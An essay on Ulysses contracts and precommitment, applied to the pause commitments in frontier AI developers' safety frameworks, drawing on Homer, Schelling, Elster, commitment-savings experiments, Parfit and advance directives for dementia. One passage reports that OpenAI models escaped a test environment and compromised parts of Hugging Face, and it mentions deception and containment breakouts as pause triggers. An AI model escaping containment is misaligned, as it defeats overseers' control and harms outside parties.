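# Ulysses contracts and the binding of better-informed successors

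## What a Ulysses contract is and why it matters for AI developers

In a Ulysses contract, someone restricts a choice that they or a successor will face later, intending the restriction to hold even if the person facing the choice wants to be released. The term is used most in medicine, for example when a patient consents while well to treatment they expect to refuse once ill. Economists and philosophers have studied much the same thing under the names precommitment and self-binding. It has recently become relevant to AI developers, several of which have promised to stop training or releasing a model if tests show certain dangers and the company lacks adequate protections. The people who have to keep such a promise will probably know more about the danger than the people who wrote it, and they may also have more to gain from breaking it.

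### The ship, the ropes and the crew

The name comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919); Ulysses is the Latin form of Odysseus. Before Ulysses sails, the goddess Circe warns him of the dangers ahead, beginning with the Sirens, whose singing draws in anyone who approaches them in ignorance. The bones of earlier listeners lie in a heap around them. She advises him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to listen himself, the crew should tie him hand and foot, upright against the mast, and add more rope if he begs them to let him go.

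Ulysses passes the warning on to the crew because he thinks one or two men alone should not know it. Near the island the wind drops and the men start rowing. He softens the wax and stops their ears, and they tie him up. The Sirens then call to him by name. Thomas Van Nortwick and Rob Hardy point out in Dickinson College Commentaries (2024) that the lure is special knowledge, since the Sirens know all that happened at Troy and all that happens on earth, and whoever listens will go home knowing more. Ulysses wants to be free and signals to the crew with his eyebrows. They row on, and two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, get up and tighten the ropes. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

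These details show the parts of any Ulysses contract. Ulysses makes the bond as the earlier self, while he can think clearly and knows from Circe what is coming. The bond restricts the later self, or later chooser, who is the same man once he hears the song. The crew are the enforcer, who keeps the bond in place against the later chooser's wishes, and the wax stops the song from working on them too. The trigger, which brings the bond into force, is the approach to the island, and the bond ends when the ship is far enough away. An order to ignore his later orders can work because neither the trigger nor the end depends on what Ulysses thinks at the mast. In other cases the later chooser is a different person, a successor who has taken over an office and inherited the bond with it.

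Circe left Ulysses some discretion, meaning freedom to decide at the time, on the information then available. Beyond the Sirens the ship could take either of two routes, and she told him to choose between them himself. She also told him not to arm himself against Scylla, the six-headed monster on one of those routes. As the danger came near he forgot, put on his armour and went on deck with two spears. The bond at the Sirens had held, but this instruction lapsed because nobody had the job of holding him to it.

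The modern theory began with two unrelated articles by economists in the mid-1950s. Robert Strotz studied consumers whose preferences change over time, so that they abandon their earlier plans. He saw precommitment as a way for the present self to impose its intentions on a short-sighted later one, and he took his epigraph from the story of the Sirens. Thomas Schelling was writing about bargaining, where people bind themselves to influence somebody else. A general who burns the bridges behind his army, for example, makes his threat to stand and fight believable. The political theorist Jon Elster made the Sirens story the standard example with his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. He later wrote a more systematic account of the kinds of self-binding, and its *Preface and Acknowledgments* describes the title essay as a discussion of "precommitment or self-binding". *The intimate contest for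 self-command* (Schelling, 1980) also discusses people who bind themselves to control their own behavior, such as by putting the alarm clock across the room or ordering lunch at half past nine, when food tempts them least. More recently, the forum post *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI* proposes arrangements that would let people hear the song without steering for the rocks.

### What AI developers have promised

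A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A frontier safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most frameworks focus on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models that act on their own. Much of their content consists of if-then commitments. For example, if a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security and monitor how people use the model.

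The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* gives the basic form of a conditional pause commitment: if a model has capability X, development or deployment must halt until mitigations Y are in place. Halting deployment is much milder, since the company can keep building. Amazon's framework commits it not to release a model that crosses its thresholds without suitable safeguards, whereas Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that, of the twelve company frameworks published by that December, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. METR, which evaluates AI models and first proposed such policies, made the count before Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026. All twelve companies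 also provided for updating their frameworks, so their future leaders can usually rewrite these commitments.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches what it calls the Critical level, until it has specified the safeguards and security standards that such a model would need. In cybersecurity, one of the triggers is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under an escape clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that this adds no meaningful risk overall, that OpenAI publicly admits the change and that it stays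 more protective than the rival. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

Ulysses relied on his crew to keep him tied up, but the leaders whom this clause restricts also decide whether the trigger has occurred and what would end the pause, and they can revise the text. The law has begun to provide something closer to an outside enforcer. In 2024, when the Carnegie Endowment published *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, most discussion was still about companies' voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though the companies still write the frameworks themselves.

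### Why the later chooser is harder to dismiss

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026), a professor of international relations at Oxford, writes that he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer the question is easy to answer, because Circe had already told Ulysses everything that bore on the decision, namely that the song would make him want to land and that men who landed died. The song in the poem is an invitation and a boast, and it taught him nothing he needed to steer the ship. His pleading gave the crew no evidence that the plan was wrong, because Circe had predicted that he might plead, and he could be expected to do so even if the plan was right. The wax therefore protected the crew from temptation without blocking any useful information.

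Without the forewarning, the later self's wishes are much harder to dismiss. Schelling recalled resolving as a boy to sleep with one blanket too few, to harden himself for exploring Antarctica. A warm boy made that decision every evening, and a cold boy woke in the night, cursed him and resolved to put the blanket back, but by the next bedtime the warm boy was in charge again. The cold boy knew far more about the cold, but he also had the stronger motive for ending the experiment. Decades later, Schelling admitted that he still did not know whether both boys would have been glad of the training had he ever reached Antarctica.

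Leaders of AI companies are in the cold boy's position, with more at stake. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are an example. In July the company's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level, so it slowed the model's development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models and a hold on its largest planned run. In September, *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The people who had to respond now had evidence that the drafters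 of the requirement, writing when the danger was hypothetical, could only guess at.

They also had reasons to want a short pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told the outlet that market pressures would help decide how long such efforts lasted. Meanwhile OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which, by Axios' account, dated from 2023. Later that September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That is a stricter starting point than a promise to stop if something alarming turns up, so the rewrite isn't proof of backsliding. Still, when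 a company rewrites a commitment just as it begins to constrain the company, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company has learned something or is giving way.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* illustrates the ambiguity. It proposes that developers behave as if they had written pause clauses some years ago, and argues that these imagined clauses should still govern what they do. Its example from 2020 would require a pause if models appear to deceive, if one breaks out of containment even in a toy setting, or if they show some degree of agency (the ability to pursue tasks on their own). A developer might answer that people in 2020 were guessing, and that years of working with agents have shown agency by itself to be a poor sign of danger. This answer has some force for agency but much less for containment, given what happened in July. For containment, it is harder to dismiss the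 suspicion that people have simply grown used to models breaking out.

### A clause for successors

The leaders of a frontier AI developer might draft a pause clause for its framework, expecting to hand over the company within three years and leave their successors bound by the clause. It would require the company to stop training any model that certain tests show to have dangerous abilities, until the company can show that its safeguards are good enough. The drafters know their present models well but have only theories about later ones. Unlike Ulysses, whom Circe warned about the Sirens, they have nobody who can confirm what their successors will face.

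Three years later, a model passes the tests. The new chief executive has test results from several generations of models, records of incidents and near misses, and a fair idea of what a rival is about to release, none of which the drafters had. The chief executive thinks the tests detect a skill that has turned out to be harmless, and that the safeguards work better than anyone had hoped. A pause would also delay a share sale that the company badly needs. The chief executive asks the board to lift the clause.

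If the drafters could read the file, they might agree that the clause was a mistake and want it lifted. They might instead find the evidence thin and conclude that the share sale is the main reason for the request. The successor's bias is the gap between what the successor wants and what the drafters would want given the same information. The board cannot observe this bias directly, because a biased chief executive and an unbiased one would make the same request and bring the same file, assembled by people who want the pause to end. A board that refused to read the file could not be swayed by clever arguments, like the crew with wax in their ears, but it might miss something true. The file could also count against release by showing a danger that the drafters never thought to test for. In that case, the clause would fail to stop a model that the drafters themselves would have stopped.

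Whether the drafters should adopt the clause depends on whether it is prudent, legitimate and durable. It is prudent if, judged by the drafters' own aims, it will lead to better decisions than leaving the successors free. Legitimacy is a separate question because Ulysses bound only himself, while the drafters propose to bind people who have not agreed to the clause and who will answer for the results. Even a prudent and legitimate clause may not hold. Bengio and colleagues report that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks are still few, and that an earlier study found companies kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. The discussion below covers prudence and legitimacy, and considers durability only where it changes the answer to one of them, as when employees or rival companies rely on a pause that never comes because the clause is abandoned as soon as it is tested.

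## Why people bind themselves, and how well they choose their bonds

### What counts as binding

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster set five conditions for binding oneself. First, a person must act now in order to make a certain later decision more likely. A smoker who throws out his cigarettes so that he won't smoke tonight meets this condition, but one who leaves them at home by accident doesn't. The act must also close off something, so putting money aside to have more choices next year doesn't count. It must change something in the outside world, so a firm decision to behave well isn't enough. It must take less effort than resisting temptation later would. Finally, it must be something the person does, so someone who has always lived in a town without bars and never moved away has not bound himself against drink.

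A bond, unlike a resolution, requires a change in the outside world. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, imagines Ulysses as an office worker walking home past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will call him in. He could bind himself by taking another street, or he could just resolve to wave and walk on. Verbeek disagrees with Elster, who thought the resolution would achieve nothing because people do what they prefer when the time comes. Verbeek argues that people with limited time and attention rely on plans, which they don't normally reopen, so having a plan gives Ulysses a real reason to keep walking. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that if people can rely on resolve in this way, binding themselves may be unnecessary. Verbeek allows, however, that new information can be a good reason to reopen a plan. A resolution is therefore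 weakest when the later chooser has learned something, and a successor never made the resolution at all.

A promise differs from both because it is owed to somebody who can enforce or waive it. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gave the example of a man who borrows from an investor to start a business. The investor will demand repayment, but nobody has any interest in holding the same man to a vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. He also pointed out that an American could not sign a contract obliging a weight-loss camp to keep him there once he asked to leave.

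A side bet leaves the later choice open but attaches a penalty to it. Someone might bet a friend that he won't smoke, but with a real friend he mostly stakes the friend's respect, and anyone else would find a large debt hard to collect unless a third party already held the cash. Delegation hands the choice to another person, as when a drinker gives a friend his car keys for the evening. The friend will normally refuse to give them back, but may hand them to a sober neighbor if a child falls ill, and the drinker can't settle that in advance. Promises, bets and delegation can all serve as bonds when they remove an option or penalize it. A pause clause that a company's leaders can rewrite at will is closer to a public resolution than to a bond.

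### Reasons for binding

Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) attributes self-binding to passion, changes of preference and two kinds of time-inconsistency, in which someone makes a plan and later prefers to drop it although nothing unexpected has happened. People bind themselves by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying access to it, or keeping themselves from learning that it exists.

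The most familiar reason people bind themselves is to guard against passion. Seneca praised Julius Caesar for burning letters that men of doubtful loyalty had written to his enemy Pompey. Caesar was not an especially angry man, but he preferred not to know whom he might be angry with. Legislatures guard against haste by delaying their decisions, for example by requiring two readings of a bill.

One kind of time-inconsistency comes from impatience. Schelling asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late movie, and says he would pay extra to have the set disconnected. The other kind arises in dealings with other people. A general burns his bridges because, if he could still retreat, he might not want to carry out his threat when the time came. Elster notes that people also bind themselves to anger, a passion they otherwise guard against, to get their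 way. This second kind of bond can be useful even if the later chooser is perfectly rational. Elster came to doubt that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding.

On Verbeek's account, expecting to disagree with one's later self is not enough to justify a bond. One also needs some reason to think the later self will judge badly. Verbeek describes Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting but expects to change his mind, as he has seen slightly older boys do. Verbeek thinks Mark should not take steps now to stay away from girls for life, because he has no reason to distrust his later judgment, since what is good for a boy of sixteen really is different. Verbeek's Ulysses does have such a reason, because he knows that beer and company may distort his view of the evening.

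### Present bias in numbers

Andreou's example of impatience is a person who would rather have $10 today than $11 tomorrow. Such a person discounts the future, meaning that benefits count for less the later they come. Discounting at a steady rate creates no need for bonds. Someone who discounts by 12 percent a day values tomorrow's $11 at $9.82, so they take the $10 today, and they would also choose $10 in seven days over $11 in eight.

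People depart from their plans when the rate at which they discount the future isn't steady. In the simplest model of present bias, a person multiplies the value of everything after today by the same fraction. In *Who Chooses Commitment*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) estimated that this fraction averaged 0.55 for members of an American gym. The members expected to behave as though it were 0.84.

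A week ahead, both sums are in the future and are discounted by the same proportion, to $5.50 and $6.05, so the person plans to wait for the $11. When the day comes, the $10 counts in full but the $11 is still worth only $6.05, so the person takes the $10. If a friend had made the $10 unavailable, the person would have received the $11 as planned.

A bond that only penalizes switching works only if the penalty is large enough. This person expects to value the $11 at $9.24 on the day, so they conclude that an immediate $1 fine for taking the $10 will be enough, because it would leave them with only $9.

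| Option | Value a week ahead | Value the person expects on the day | Actual value on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 at once | $5.50 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $10 at once, less a $1 fine | $4.95 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| $11 a day later | $6.05 | $9.24 | $6.05 |

With the fine in place, the person expects to wait, because they predict that waiting will seem worth $9.24, more than the $9 left if they take the money at once and pay the fine. When the time comes, waiting seems worth only $6.05, so they take the money and pay the fine. They end up with $9, a dollar less than they would have had with no bond. Only a fine of more than $3.95 would have made them wait.

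The calculation also assumes that waiting is the right plan. Suppose the person learns during the week that the $11 has a 15 percent chance of not being paid. Waiting is now worth $9.35 on average, so even someone with no present bias should take the $10, and a bond that removed that option would do harm. An onlooker might not be able to tell this case from impatience, since in both the person had planned to wait and now wants the money. Carrera and colleagues, like many economists, judge welfare by the longer view, which leaves out the extra weight people put on today. This corrects for impatience, but not for any mistakes the earlier self made about the facts.

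Andreou describes another consequence of unsteady discounting. A person may want to spend a little spare money today and start saving with the next paycheck. Each self in turn favors saving for retirement, as long as a later self does it. A pause clause may appeal to its drafters for the same reason, since the pause would fall in someone else's term of office.

### Losing command, and the captain who did not

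Schelling wrote that people sometimes act as if two selves were taking turns in command, and impatience is only one way this happens. A man who won't get out of bed is missing part of his usual self, because he can't yet picture the consequences of being late. Schelling compared a person's preferences to a map, part of which is dark when the person is half awake. When someone is overexcited, perhaps after a success or a great relief, a few places are so brightly lit that the rest might as well be dark, and he may give his money away. An infatuated person may care about one thing to the exclusion of others for long enough to propose marriage or join the foreign legion. Schelling grouped anger, revenge and patriotism with infatuation. Panic stops people from making the parachute jump they signed up for. Schelling had once seen a film in which a fisherman cut off his thumb to escape a giant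 clam as the tide rose, and he wondered whether he himself would have drowned before he could do the same.

In the easy cases, a bystander readily sides with the earlier self because the later one is overlooking something. Schelling's main example is harder. In an early film of *Moby Dick*, after the whale severed Captain Ahab's leg, the ship's blacksmith came to seal the stump with a red-hot iron. Three sailors held Ahab down while he begged them not to burn him. He understood what would happen to an untreated wound, he asked in plain language, and until the iron touched him "he knew exactly what was afoot." The sailors ignored him, and he later showed no sign of resenting it.

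Schelling first thought this was an easy case, then began to doubt it. He was sure that in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards, but he was saying so in comfort, not facing the iron. The thanks would not prove much either, because if his other leg turned out to need burning too, he might take them back for fear that the sailors would think he wanted it done again. He noticed a similar bias in his views on getting up in the morning, since he wrote only when he was awake and so never recorded the views of the self that might prefer to stay in bed. He eventually decided that he had no way to weigh an hour of extreme pain against a life, and that he was simply siding with the Ahab who wanted to live.

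In his bunk, however, Ahab learned how frightening the treatment was, but nothing new about whether he needed it. A chief executive with three years of test results may have learned something new about whether a pause is needed, and Schelling's other examples are closer to that case. Suppose a man has arranged to forfeit money if anyone catches him smoking, then discovers that he is dying anyway or that he is one of the people whom tobacco does not harm. Schelling wondered what procedure could release him from a commitment "skillfully designed to make it impossible to back out". He also worried that the wrong self might make the commitment first. If the law enforced vows, Mr. Hyde could oblige Dr. Jekyll to keep in stock the drink that turns him into Hyde.

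### How well people choose

In field experiments, people who bound themselves often misjudged how they would behave later, and many picked a bond that didn't suit them.

The best-known experiment, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), is also among the most encouraging. The researchers worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer clients an account that barred withdrawals until a date or total they chose themselves. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account. The bank made exceptions for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area, but nobody used them in the first six months. Of 710 clients who got the offer, 202 accepted. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to accept, as the theory predicts. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to receive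 the offer than in the control group, a difference of 411 pesos, or about $8.

The average does not show how many savers failed. John (2015) points out in *When Commitment Fails* that half of the 202 deposited nothing after the opening 100 pesos. Of the 62 who had chosen a target amount, only six reached it within the year. The others could not withdraw their money until they reached their target, except in an emergency.

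In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher bond with the same bank. They offered smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money of those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity. Eleven percent of the smokers signed up, committing 550 pesos ($11) on average. Smokers who got the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass at six months, and 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake. That is a large effect for smoking, since only 9 to 15 percent of the control group had quit by then.

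Even so, 66 percent of the smokers who signed up failed to quit. Giné and colleagues suggest that some were overconfident, while others may have known the odds and wanted to make a serious attempt. Those who failed had deposited less, which limited their losses, and several said they had at least cut down. The paper discloses that Giné's coauthors had ties to stickK, which sells commitment contracts online. Karlan was its president and Zinman was an adviser.

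John tested directly whether people choose strong enough bonds. Her 913 participants came from low-income areas near two branches of another Philippine bank, and each drew up a savings plan with a marketer. The bank offered half of them an account that required regular deposits, with a penalty for missing them, payable to charity. Clients set the penalty, above a minimum. The bank offered another quarter an account that only restricted withdrawals, and offered the remaining quarter neither. Of those offered the account with penalties, 27 percent accepted, compared with 42 percent for the other account. By the goal date each person had set, the offer of the account with penalties had raised average bank savings by 585 pesos, about four times the effect of the other offer.

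Yet 55 percent of the clients who took the account with penalties defaulted, and the penalty cost them about a day's wage. Four in five had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John thinks bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because almost everyone either stopped after the opening deposit or completed the plan, whereas illness or lost income would have made people stop at different points. She found some support for two other explanations, overoptimism about income and conflict within households. But the people who seemed most aware of their present bias were less likely to take the account, and less likely to default if they did. Like the person with the $1 fine, many of the others apparently knew they had a problem but underestimated it. Laura Derksen, Jason Kerwin and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025 from a trial of HIV testing in Malawi, where a substantial share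 of the people who staked money lost it.

The gym experiment gives a reason to doubt that people who accept a bond have thought it through. Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so it should appeal only to people who want to push themselves. It was chosen by 64 percent when the target was 8 visits, 49 percent for 12 and 32 percent for 16. But the researchers also offered $80 only for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 percent accepted that. About half of the people who signed up to go more also signed up to go less, though nobody trying to manage their self-control would want both. The researchers checked whether people had confused the two offers or weren't paying attention, and concluded that neither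 explained the result. They think many participants misjudged what an unfamiliar contract was worth to them.

Some participants, chosen at random, also saw their own past attendance and learned that members tend to overestimate how often they will go. They became more realistic about their own attendance and less interested in the contracts. The contracts did change behavior, since people randomly assigned the 12-visit contract went 3.51 more times on average. But by the researchers' estimate, people who chose a contract to go more were worse off by about $8 to $19 each on average, depending on the target. A bond can therefore work as intended and still leave the person who chose it worse off. A simple payment per visit, offered to everyone and set to produce the same extra exercise, did much better in their model.

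These stakes were small, and the leaders of an AI company have lawyers and staff to help them draft a clause, but they could still make the same kinds of errors. They might underestimate how badly their successors will want to be released, or choose a trigger or penalty that does not fit the danger. Practice seems to help. Carrera and colleagues cite a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, which found that data-entry workers' demand for commitment contracts came to match signs of present bias only after they had tried the contracts repeatedly. The drafters of a pause clause are unlikely to get that practice, because the clause may not take effect until after they have left.

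## Which self has authority when the two disagree

Someone may choose a constraint wisely and still ask to be released when it begins to hurt. Both wishes belong to the same person, so the earlier one has no obvious authority over the later one. People ordinarily let the later wish decide. As Schelling noted, someone who books a ski holiday eight months ahead is only trying to guess what they will want when the time comes. American law does not let anyone write a will that they cannot change. Anyone who holds Ulysses to his first order therefore has to explain why his case is different.

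Simple rules don't explain which self should have authority. In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) consider several that economists might apply when a person's preferences reverse. They find it arbitrary to always favour the present self or always favour the first. The former rule would let a person escape any Ulysses contract, and the latter would prevent anyone from correcting an early mistake. Counting how many of a person's successive selves prefer each option could let a long foolish phase outweigh a short sensible one. Giving extra weight to the mature years requires deciding which years those are, and people also contradict themselves in middle age.

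Courts have had the same difficulty. *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) discusses *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a Massachusetts case about a couple who froze embryos during fertility treatment. Their consent forms gave the wife the embryos if the couple separated, but when they divorced, the husband objected. The court held that the forms were not a binding agreement between the two. It added that it would not have enforced even a clear agreement that made someone a parent against his will. Matsumura replies that the husband was also making a choice about parenthood when he signed, so the importance of parenthood cannot explain why his second choice should override his first.

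Perhaps a third self could settle the disagreement. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, bases his account of commitment on a later self who looks back on both the self who made the plan and the self who had to carry it out. Similarly, a friend holding someone's cigarettes might ask whether the smoker will be glad of it next year. But being bound can shape the person who later approves of it, and if the friend gives the cigarettes back, the smoker may be content next year and approve of that instead.

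The people who write about these cases aren't neutral judges either. Schelling admitted that he wrote only when awake, and added that bystanders have their own stakes. He had given up smoking and preferred people near him not to smoke. He also reported Elster's proposal for identifying the authentic self. Typically one self plans ahead to restrict the other, which thinks only about the present episode, and Elster took this as a reason to side with the planner. The person who drafts a Ulysses contract will nearly always pass that test, and so will a philosopher writing about one.

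### The Russian and his wife

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) explained how a later self might lack the power to grant a release. He compared the survival of a person to that of a nation. It may have been unclear whether the same nation survived the Norman Conquest, but someone who knows how far the people and the political system continued knows all there is to know. On what Parfit called the Complex View, a person's survival likewise consists in links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be strong or weak. Where they are weak, we may speak of an earlier and a later self almost as we speak of two people.

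Derek Parfit's example is a young Russian of the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. The young man is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

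Parfit accepts the common belief that a person of sound mind can always waive a promise made to him. It follows that the Russian husband can release his wife only if he is the person to whom she made the promise. She made it to the young socialist, and if she now regards her husband as that man's successor, he can no more release her than a dead friend could. Parfit agrees that clouded judgment explains why a friend may ignore an addict's pleas for cigarettes, or why the crew may ignore Odysseus at the mast. His argument does not rely on any such confusion in the husband, who is sober and has merely stopped being a socialist.

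Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the same division between selves invalidates the original gift. If the middle-aged landowner is a different person, the young man had no right to sign away the land. Parfit finds it plausible that a promise can bind only the self who makes it, however it is worded. Calling the document a gift instead of a promise would not help, since nobody can give away what another person will own. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed after twenty years, so the promise may no longer bind her. If a change of self resembles death, she may even be the young man's widow, and a widow would not have the wife's power to revoke the document.

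Parfit has a partial reply, because he thinks the links between selves weaken gradually and seldom break. The wife could then keep some of her obligation to the young man. But the husband also keeps many of his memories and traits, so, as Beck points out, he should keep some of his power to release her. It is unclear whether the two cancel out. Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that even if no deep fact makes someone identical with the future occupant of their body, they have practical reasons to regard themselves and that occupant as the same agent. This would restore both the young man's authority over the estate and the older man's authority to change his mind.

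The nobleman therefore faces a dilemma. If he is binding himself, he can later release his wife, and if he is binding someone else, he needs a right to do so, which his ideals do not give him. In Parfit's 1984 retelling, as Beck quotes it, the young man calls his future self "corrupted". Someone who thinks that running an estate might teach a person something about socialism would not use that word.

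### Margo's happy dementia

The case for the earlier self looks strongest when the later one can no longer reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes an advance directive as instructions that someone leaves for their medical care in case they lose decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, defended the authority of such instructions under the name precedent autonomy. He assumed that a person survives even severe dementia, and conceded that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions without this assumption.

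Dworkin thinks we should respect people's choices because autonomy lets them shape their lives by their own values, whether or not they do it well. The reason can't be only that people usually know best what is good for them, he argues, because we let people smoke even when they themselves believe that smoking is bad for them. On his view, someone with severe dementia has lost the general capacity to shape their life by their values, so their present choices have no authority of that kind. Their last competent decision about how others should treat them in this condition therefore stands, even if they now want the opposite. Dworkin insists that it must be an actual decision made with the present circumstances in view, rather than a family's guess at what the patient would have wanted.

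Dworkin tested the argument on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one, and who then begs when he needs blood. Dworkin says that if the man is still competent, the doctors should give him the transfusion, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. The plea is a new exercise of his autonomy, since giving way to temptation can be autonomous. If he is deranged when he begs, the doctors should respect the document. Precedent autonomy gives very little support to Ulysses contracts in general, because on this account a competent later self can cancel one at any time.

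Dworkin later applied the idea to Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, recounts how Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, met her. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she became demented. He concluded that doctors should follow it, and that doing so would serve her interests as well as her autonomy. He argued that people have experiential interests in things they enjoy and critical interests in what makes their lives good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so he thought her earlier view should still govern.

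Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, sided with Margo's present self. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In an earlier article, quoted in Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024), she held that patients' interests depend on their present physical and mental capacities, and that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many patients with severe impairments. On this view, if Margo cannot care about the shape of her whole life, it cannot be a reason to let her die, but her enjoyment is a reason to treat her.

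Dresser's position would be easier to accept if Margo had misjudged what dementia would be like. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014) describes a woman called Rupina who refuses future treatment even though she knows that dementia often progresses slowly and that some patients seem quite content. The article still uses her case to question whether past desires bear on a person's well-being. Dworkin could reply that someone like Rupina is worried about the life she will have led, and that being content later doesn't address that worry. He admitted that people might find it inhumane to refuse treatment to a patient who pleads for life, but he thought that treating her for that reason would violate her autonomy.

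The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska objects on different grounds that many people with Alzheimer's disease still value things. They can think themselves right or wrong about what matters and can feel pride or shame. Carter suggests Dworkin might answer that nobody would treat new values announced under a powerful hallucinogen as authentic, and that dementia also alters the mind. But Carter does not accept that faithfulness to a lifelong character is the right standard. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music. Years later, Carter noticed how bad the music was and gave up the idea. The eighteen-year-old might have called this a betrayal, but it looks more like an improvement in judgment. Carter would overrule Margo's directive in a simple case, where a painless treatment would save her life.

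### Values that are still the person's own

Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, proposes a test designed for Ulysses contracts. A person has authority to enter one only to the extent that her earlier request expresses the values she still holds later better than her later request does. The test makes sense if a person's requests have authority because they express her values, and people sometimes express their own values badly. A drinker who asked a friend to hold his car keys may demand them back at midnight, though he cares as much as ever about not killing anyone. His earlier request expresses that value better, so the friend should keep the keys.

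The test gives a different answer about the nobleman than his wife does. If the older man has really given up socialism, the document expresses values he no longer holds and loses its authority. If he is still a socialist who has panicked over a debt, the document may keep its authority. The younger man's confidence that his ideals are essential to him doesn't settle whether it does.

Which self has authority then depends on when a value is still someone's own. Franklin-Hall's later article offers a useful answer, although it concerns well-being and leaves this kind of authority aside. His example is Ms. Bell, who has advanced dementia and is happily giving her family heirlooms to neighbors and friends. Keeping them in the family used to mean a great deal to her, but when her daughter reminds her of this, she tends to make a joke and change the subject. Franklin-Hall asks whether Ms. Bell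 is answerable for having dropped the old value. He argues that a person can revise a value only if she can still understand what it was and why she held it. If she cannot, she has lost the value without revising it, and it remains her last authentic verdict. Her pleasure in giving still counts. This position is less drastic than either side's position on Margo, since it does not give all the authority to one period of a person's life.

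*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting someone's autonomy requires honoring only the desires attributable to them now, so respect for autonomy no longer supports a directive once the patient has lost the attitudes behind it. A defender of the test can reply to this objection that a value may remain someone's own even when they aren't thinking about it, such as when they are frightened or asleep. Dementia is harder to answer this way, because Ms. Bell may never get the old value back.

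Another objection is practical. The enforcer usually decides what the bound person really values, and can always refuse a plea by calling it out of character. Franklin-Hall's account at least suggests better evidence. The enforcer can ask the later self to state the old reason fairly and say what is wrong with it. This works better against confusion than against temptation, since someone can state the old reason perfectly and reject it because of a bribe. Passing an ordinary competence test may not be enough. *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* points out that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who meets the usual standard may still be less competent than when they signed.

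### The power to change one's mind

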